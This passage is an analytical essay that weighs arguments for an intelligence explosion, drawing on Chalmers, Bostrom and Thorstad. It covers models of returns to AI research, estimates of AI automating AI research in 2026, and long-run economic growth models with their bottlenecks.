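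Chalmers offers two reasons to believe premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers object that a simulated brain wouldn't really understand anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a machine that merely acted like a superintelligence would change the world just as much.

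Premise 2 depends on whether the method used to build the first human-level AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Simulating brains has a similar drawback, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people can usually improve a program or a learning method after it first works. Today's AI systems come from machine learning, so they fit this premise well.

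Premise 3 is Good's loop. It rests on the claim that skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If each system can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers writes that the argument would fail if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence, or were not intelligent enough to build anything better than themselves. He thinks both are unlikely, since it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached that limit. He takes a third possibility, diminishing returns, more seriously. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the one before, all the generations together add only about 21 percent.

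An explosion might also happen in an ability that nobody cares much about. Chalmers restates the argument without the word "intelligence" to show this. The restated argument needs one ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of the same ability, and a second ability that people value and that rises along with the first. He finds the link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, although a brilliant designer might be able to create happy systems. This is a serious gap in the claim that AI will vastly improve human life, because better programming doesn't automatically bring better lives.

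Finally, people or machines might choose not to build more intelligent successors. Chalmers considers this the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that Alan Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person was the difference between inventing the computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both replies are good, and the example does not show that returns stay high through dozens of generations.

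### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the problem into two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If both double, the system's intelligence keeps rising at the same rate.

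If a system contributes to its own design in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls, so that an extra unit of intelligence takes half as much effort once the system is twice as intelligent. In his example, constant human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months before the system starts to help. Thorstad reports that the system's intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity 18 months after it starts helping. These figures follow if the system's effort initially equals that of its makers.

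Bostrom offers several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly simplify the first simulated brain, give an AI system far more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of these could happen, but sees no reason to think that together they would cause an intelligence explosion. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight into software might be enough, which is possible, but nobody has given evidence that such an insight exists.

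To argue that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom treats Moore's law as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, which leads to the most important of his five objections to the singularity hypothesis.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

#### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and later catches take longer. His main example is chip research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept Moore's law going only by spending vastly more on research. The decline looks worse in medicine. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the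 2000s. Thorstad argues that using AI researchers wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

He is right about that, but an eighteenfold fall weakens the case for an intelligence explosion less than it seems to. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years, so each doubling needed only about 14 percent more research than the one before. In the simple model of computers that speed up their own improvement, growth keeps accelerating unless each doubling needs at least 100 percent more research than the last.

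The comparison still makes an explosion look too likely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that Bloom's figures count spending on equipment as well as researchers, while better AI supplies only the researchers. Chip factories still have to be built. But the eighteenfold fall can rule out an explosion only if intelligence, or at least research ability, rises much more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad believes it does.

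#### Performance rises more slowly than computing power

The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad reasonably doubts that they did. He cites a survey of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

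Part of this result comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating therefore rises linearly while its odds of winning rise exponentially. Chalmers had already noticed that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one.

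Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, is now an obvious candidate, but it only partly meets the challenge because it doesn't measure intelligence itself.

#### Bottlenecks

AI development faces the same limit as the research project that can go only ten times faster while people still do a tenth of it. Thorstad thinks some part of the work will nearly always be hard to speed up. New hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and it isn't plausible that all of these will become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Software has limits too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, which AI can make at most twice as efficient. They expect "growth spurts",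 in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and then progress stalls.

The best reply is that the slow tenth of the work might shrink. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Whether it would is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Even a permanent tenfold limit would be extraordinary, since it would allow a decade of research in a year.

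#### Physical limits

Chipmakers are running into heat and cost problems, and their smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Thorstad concludes that any way of improving AI will eventually meet limits like these. His opponents agree, and Chalmers says only that the human brain is unlikely to be close to the physical limits, which leaves room for machines to go well beyond it. Limits determine how far an explosion could go, but they give little reason to think it won't start unless we can estimate how far away they are.

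#### The burden of proof

Thorstad also argues that the hypothesis is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. It requires very fast growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, but most things that grow quickly soon slow down, as world population did.

But very fast growth is already normal in AI software. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is nearly three orders of magnitude, and people, not AI, did most of the work. Thorstad's standard still seems fair for the claim that growth will speed up and stay fast for several more orders of magnitude, though a much smaller chance of this happening could justify taking precautions.

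### Orders of magnitude of what?

Thorstad objects that people who predict enormous increases in intelligence never explain what they are measuring. He quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a general intelligence "2–3 orders of magnitude greater than the human level". IQ can't be the unit, because IQ scores only place people relative to an average set at 100. A score of 200 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence, and a score of 100,000 means nothing. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse uses no numbers, so it avoids this problem but can't support a claim about orders of magnitude.

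Researchers can instead define the phrase by how much work AI could do. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems use around 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person a day. If AI matched expert researchers and took no more computing power to run than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ.

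That is an increase of several orders of magnitude in a quantity with a clear unit, but it isn't an increase in intelligence. Twenty million competent researchers might never have an idea that one genius would have. They would also interfere with each other's work, and many would repeat each other's experiments.

Thorstad's charge is correct, but we can still ask whether progress will accelerate. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in software efficiency raises a model's test score by 2 percent, and that a 1 percent rise in the score raises research output by half a percent. A 1 percent rise in efficiency then raises research output by 1 percent. Squaring every score changes the two figures to 4 percent and a quarter of a percent, but research output still rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues likewise note that the choice of scale for capability doesn't affect the strength of the loop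 in their model. But the claim that "it will be a thousand times more intelligent than us" lacks support, as does any estimate of benefits that starts from it.

### The condition for acceleration

Recent models replace intelligence with A, the efficiency of AI software, which is roughly how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Research raises A according to this equation:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

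L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ shows how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β shows how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δL<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

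With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down whenever β is above zero. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is computing power, K, multiplied by efficiency, so L = KA. Substituting this gives:

growth rate = δK<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, even with no new computers. Efficiency then follows the hyperbolic version of the growth equation, with an exponent of 1 + λ − β. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, but growth accelerates only if the larger workforce speeds up research more than the harder problems slow it down.

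Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the "returns to research effort". The table shows how much the results depend on this ratio, assuming that λ is 1, computing power stays constant, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

| λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
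|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 6,700 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 times | about 20 years |
| 1 | the same | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2.4 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 times | 1.3 years |
| 3.2 | 0.62 times | 1.0 years |

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson as one of the studies estimating that software progress would not accelerate without the extra feedback from AI labour. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the ratio. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research, and their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would be enough for an explosion. But the 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only one of the three lies entirely above 1, and together they cover practically the whole table, so this evidence is too weak to distinguish one year from 6,700 years.

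The estimates also have known biases. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true ratio lower than estimated. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training, which would make it higher.

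Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three areas to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. On these figures, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. With a λ of 1 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

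*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models research in many sectors, including hardware, and allows higher output to fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of research elsewhere. The model reaches a singularity within six years. If its equations describe AI research correctly, full automation of software research would need only a little automation in other sectors to produce explosive growth.

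*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same condition, λ/β > 1, and calls the evidence on whether AI research meets it inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

### Whether computing power would run short

The derivation leaves out experiments, which require computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. Twenty million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

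Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how large the experiments must be. Suppose an idea has to be tested at close to the scale of the best current models. Better software reduces the computation needed for a given test, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model with the same computers, so a realistic test grows by the same factor. The number of useful experiments stays the same, however many researchers want to run them. A 2025 paper by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu addresses this problem, and Chan and colleagues conclude from it that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in this way.

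Researchers may be able to learn enough from small tests, however. They already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and better researchers might make these predictions more accurate. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power by looking at how AI companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. A company could settle much of the dispute by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, and a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computers, or both.

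Training also takes time, and the longest runs now last three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, so the third doubling would have to take less time than training a leading model. Companies can improve a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Their figure of a year and a half therefore looks optimistic.

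Training data might also run short. According to one forecast, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In programming and mathematics, AI systems can make their own training material by attempting problems and checking the answers. But finding out whether a drug works still requires biological experiments, which take time.

### How much AI research AI was doing in 2026

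In 2023, AI systems could complete only research tasks that take an expert seconds. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete tasks that take hours or days. METR's time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds only half the time, at first doubled about every seven months and since 2024 has doubled about every three months. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028. But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so the forecast extends far beyond the range that the tests cover.

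According to Anthropic's internal figures, AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. A more useful measure is the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. If AI did that 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research and development would go only about 1.35 times faster. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. An outside group could check them, but none of the estimates here comes from a group that has done so.

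The amount of code is an even worse measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't mean its research went eight times faster. People's impressions of their own work suggest smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document on one of its models gives a figure of roughly four times.

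Tests of particular abilities give mixed results. AI systems have found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts did. An automated system produced a research paper that passed peer review, though at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. According to the company reports that Cunningham and colleagues review, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimization problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. GPT-6 still can't complete some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can.

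### Why the loop was not yet self-sustaining

The share of work that AI does doesn't measure how strong the loop is, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and stress that it doesn't necessarily follow once AI can do all AI research. Contrary to what Good expected, the loop can still fade if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

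They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research:** how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. They put both at a tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability:** a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
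- **The effect of capability on research:** how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point. This is the least certain of the three.

The product must be greater than 1, so a one-point gain must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each improvement leads to about 0.6 of another, so the chain of improvements dies out unless people keep adding labour and computers. The feedback still makes progress considerably faster.

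This is the most direct estimate available, but a small change in the inputs reverses the answer. The tripling of software efficiency is one of several estimates, and another puts progress across the whole process at tenfold a year. At that rate, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. A lower estimate of 2.5 times a year raises the threshold to about 18 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return and make an explosion harder to reach.

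Cunningham and colleagues present their result as a rough calculation and say the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, also think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Their paper benefits from knowledge of the leading companies but is hardly independent of them. The companies could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

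Even a self-sustaining loop might accelerate only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from "broad" ones, which produce things of value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. This makes Chalmers's worry about unrelated abilities more precise. AI could quite plausibly become extremely good at making AI software more efficient while improving much more slowly at medicine, because a computer can test a faster algorithm in seconds but can't test a dementia treatment that way.

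## Whether machine intelligence makes technology and output grow explosively

An intelligence explosion would at first change only what happens inside data centres. The second premise of the argument for the benefit claim is that technology and output would then grow faster too. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, and economists call growth explosive at about 30 percent. People who expect such a jump point out that growth has sped up at least as much before. They also argue that standard economic theory gives a reason for it to happen again once machines can do people's work.

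### Three growth modes

Robin Hanson, who questioned Vinge about timing in 1998, also looked for a pattern in the history of growth. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) combines estimates of world output over two million years. Three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the estimates well. His simpler model adds the modes together, and the one he prefers also lets an old mode and a new one compete with or reinforce each other.

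| Mode | Doubling time, simpler model | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred model, each growth mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. If the next change is similar, the economy will start doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson's December 2000 revision shortens this to days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times as large after a year, which is hard to take literally.

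The pattern rests on only two historical changes from one economic mode to another, plus a third that Hanson got by counting the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. When he assumed that the industrial mode would last for as many doublings as the economic modes before it, his preferred model put the next change in 1976 or 1996, dates that had already passed.

That model has also predicted growth poorly since. Its doubling time of 6.3 years is shorter than the 15 years the economy was taking to double in 2000, because Hanson thought the industrial mode was still taking over and growth would keep speeding up. Instead, the next doubling took about 19 years.

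### Fitting one curve to all of history

Other economists see one long acceleration instead of separate modes. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains it with two assumptions. The first is that inventing an idea takes the same effort however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves technology faster. The second is that technology limited population for most of history, so better farming fed more people instead of making each person richer. If both are true, the population's growth rate should rise in proportion to its size, as in von Foerster's formula.

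Kremer's figures fit this fairly well until recently. In 1800 there were about 900 million people, and the population was growing by 0.6 percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, and the population was growing by 2 percent a year, so both its size and its growth rate had more than tripled. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those that started with more people later had faster growth in technology and population.

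The most careful fit, Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), models world output instead of population, starting from 10,000 BC, and allows for random shocks such as plagues. Roodman estimates the exponent r in the growth equation at 1.55, which means that each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 percent. Because r is above 1, the model has a singularity, with a median date of 2047. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, calculated in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model gives a 50 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth by 2043.

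Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he concludes that a system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, so the future might hold an explosion, a collapse or some mixture of the two.

Most of the growth in these figures came from population growth. Roodman puts world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, or $400 a year for each of 4 million people. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion, about 46,000 times as much, but the population had grown to 7.7 billion, so output per person had risen only about 24-fold. Over twelve thousand years that included the agricultural and industrial revolutions, total output therefore rose by more than four and a half orders of magnitude, and output per person by less than one and a half.

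### Unreliable data and a missing acceleration

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) traces estimates of early world output to their sources and finds most of them extremely unreliable. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued a much older trend. A single jump in growth fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

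In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely accepted the criticism of the data. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for AD 1 would remove the apparent speed-up over the following 1,500 years, and the real error could easily be larger. But he thought a continuous acceleration fits the better figures since 1500 much more closely than a few separate exponentials, and needs fewer adjustable numbers.

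In his comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rates rise in exact proportion to the size of the economy, but that a much weaker link is enough for a singularity. Roodman also found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in episodes, and that all of the episodes are behind us.

His own tests favour the view that growth came in episodes. He fitted his model to the data up to a given date and checked how well it forecast the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far above the middle of the forecasts, so the nineteenth century looks like a break from earlier growth. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the forecasts.

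The recent slowdown is a bigger problem for these curves than poor ancient data, because the recent data are good. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. If Kremer's mechanism worked for ten thousand years, something must have stopped it.

Davidson (2021) explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* why growth accelerated for most of history. More ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In about 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as the theory implies.

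On this account, we can't use the historical curves to predict when growth will explode, because the process that produced them has ended. But they do support the claim that growth accelerates when output can be turned into more people who think and work. AI might restore this condition by letting us turn output into machines that think and work.

### Workers that can be built

A profitable company can buy more machines, but it can only get more workers by hiring them away from other work, and a country's supply of workers depends on births, immigration and schooling. If AI systems could do everything workers do, people could spend output on more workers as easily as on more machines. Davidson expects the old loop to start again, with AI systems in place of children.

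Some rough arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Suppose the economy doubles everything that output can buy.

- **With human workers only.** Twice as many machines raise output by about 23 percent, because the number of workers hasn't changed. Twice as much research effort eventually raises technology by about 25 percent. Output grows about 1.5 times, which is less than the doubling that went in, so the loop fades.
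- **With AI workers.** Machines and labour both double, which doubles output, and better technology raises it by another 25 percent. Output grows 2.5 times, more than went in, so each round pays for a larger one.

The 25 percent comes from Bloom's research on how ideas become harder to find, so the calculation already allows for declining research productivity. The condition for acceleration is also easier to meet than the condition for a software explosion, because the economy can build more computers and factories as well as improve software.

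*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) presents this as one of three arguments for explosive growth and shows that it still holds if some inputs, such as land, can't increase at all. In the paper's model, growth accelerates as long as doubling all the other inputs would raise output by at least 60 percent with no change in technology.

Their second argument is that AI workers might be cheap enough for their numbers alone to produce 30 percent growth, even without better technology. If society reinvests a fifth of its output, this happens when an AI worker costs no more than about $15,000. They thought the computing for one would cost roughly that much in 2023, if software ran as efficiently as a human brain.

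The close match is less impressive than it looks, because the figure depends on a guess about how much computation a brain does and leaves out the cost of robots, which most physical work would need. A guess ten times higher would rule out explosive growth at 2023 prices. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, so that would delay explosive growth by roughly eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu mention another weakness in the argument for explosive growth. If the world's population and output both doubled, people would be no richer on average. AI workers are supposed to make people richer because humans would consume what the AIs produce, but the economy would then have to supply each person with far more, or far better, goods. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the richest people already consume vastly more than the average. Raising everyone to that level would increase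 output by orders of magnitude and, if resources allowed it, would require no new inventions.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They report that Davidson gives explosive growth a 30 percent chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They also warn that they are applying growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

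### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI will more likely than not bring a hundred years of technological progress in ten. To show how strange that would be, they imagine the century after 1925 happening in ten years. People would have walked on the moon by 1929, and the first atomic bomb would have been tested only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

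They compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The number of AI systems that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year a computer could run ten times as many and the computing power available for them rose two and a half times. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of the world's research, but the total starts to multiply once AI does as much research as people do.

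Ten times as much progress requires far more than ten times as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, effort rises fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years, which would bring more than 300 years of progress.

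That leaves out laboratories and experiments, which they admit would slow progress. To allow for this, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still easily meets. But the size of this allowance is a guess, and a million more researchers won't necessarily shorten a five-year drug trial.

They have three replies to this. First, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments, and could replace some experiments with simulations. Second, people would have a strong incentive to build more laboratories, and later to staff them with robots. Third, overall progress is an average across fields, so a field that stands still needn't hold back the rest. If half of all fields went twenty times faster and the other half stopped, the average would still be ten times today's rate.

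The averaging argument is weaker than the other two, at least for predicting how people will live. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there could be a century of progress even if medicine didn't advance at all, as long as fields such as mathematics and computer science advanced enough. Fields also depend on each other. A battery design, for example, is of little use until someone can manufacture the materials.

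At 2 percent growth a year, output per person rises about sevenfold in a century. Compressing that century into a decade would require astonishing growth of about 22 percent a year, but the total rise would still be less than one order of magnitude. The 300 years in the conservative scenario would bring a rise of about 380-fold, still short of a thousandfold.

### Bottlenecks

The main argument against explosive growth is that cheap, plentiful work of one kind doesn't replace scarce work of another. In a 2018 paper that Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model AI as the latest stage of automation. Their model can produce faster growth, or even a singularity, if AI automates research. It can also produce an economy where machines do nearly everything but growth stays modest, because the few tasks left to people are essential and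 improve slowly.

As machines make some things cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to whatever machines can't improve. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Mozart's day.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero the two are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and that automated tasks and all other tasks have equal weight. Then:

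total output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/h)

Here a is the output of the automated tasks and h is the output of the others, both measured against today's level of 1. If h stays at 1, the total rises to 1.82 when a reaches 10 and to 1.998 when a reaches 1,000. The total stays below 2 however large a becomes, so raising automated output alone cannot quite double the economy.

For output to rise a thousandfold in this way, the tasks that AI can't do must have a weight of less than a thousandth. But this assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else. If they and their equipment all move to the remaining tasks, h rises too, and the limit is much higher.

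| Weight of the tasks AI can't do | Largest rise if nobody moves | Largest rise if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 10 percent | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| About 3 percent | About 32-fold | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 percent | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |

The truth probably lies between the two columns, since a programmer who loses their job would need years to retrain as a surgeon. The results also depend heavily on the elasticity, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for the American economy. If half of all tasks remain and everyone moves, the limit is about 3.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.45 and about 200-fold at 0.87. Nobody knows whether those estimates apply to the tasks that advanced AI would leave to people.

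Automated output also has limits. If AI only ever added nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated. Speed matters too, because a hundredfold rise over a century averages 4.7 percent growth a year. To average 30 percent, the same rise would have to happen within about 17 years.

Bottlenecks can severely limit the gains from more software. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so on the same assumptions, with nobody changing jobs, an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2 percent richer. That is a fair estimate of the gain from having much more of the software we already use. It seems too low for software that could do most office work, because such software would take over tasks that are not now counted as software.

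In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks "weak links". Computers can do enormous calculations in an instant, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. He concludes that growth won't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these slow tasks. He adds that weak links might bring the dangers of AI sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain.

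### Whether machines could take over the remaining tasks

One reply is that the weight of the tasks left to people isn't fixed. If AI does the office work and robots do the physical work, very little may remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an "industrial explosion" in which robots mine materials, make parts and assemble more robots and factories, so that a shortage of workers no longer limits production.

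Robots are a long way from this. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to "an extremely drunk person". But they think the main obstacle is control, a problem that better AI could solve, and that mass production would lower the cost. Their example is solar power, whose price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price has therefore fallen by about 27 percent with each doubling of capacity. Robots might not follow the same curve, because a robot hand has dozens of moving parts and a solar panel has none.

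Governments might also keep people in some jobs, for example by requiring a human doctor or judge. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries that declined to regulate would gain so much. They cite England, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans for decades, until the government repealed them in the 1840s. This precedent supports their view only partly, because a law about who may treat patients in a country's own hospitals is much easier to enforce than a ban on exporting blueprints.

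Some bottlenecks would remain even with perfect robots. Land near city centres would still be scarce, and many people would want a human nanny, priest or football team even if a machine did the job better. Erdil and Besiroglu complain, with some justice, that people who raise these points rarely say how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow. If such tasks make up a few percent of output, total output could still rise tenfold or even a hundredfold, but a thousandfold rise would be much harder.

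### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, suggested looking for early signs of a singularity. He built a growth model that contains one and worked out what economic statistics should look like as it approached.

*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives the assumptions behind a typical run. The amount of labour is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital, such as computers and software, is 1.25. With any elasticity above 1, machines can eventually replace people almost entirely. Labour therefore limits output less as machines improve, and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant.

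Growth accelerates slowly, though. At an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital has to rise 32-fold relative to labour to double the ratio of capital's income to labour's. Improvements of 10 percent a year alone would take about 36 years to do that.

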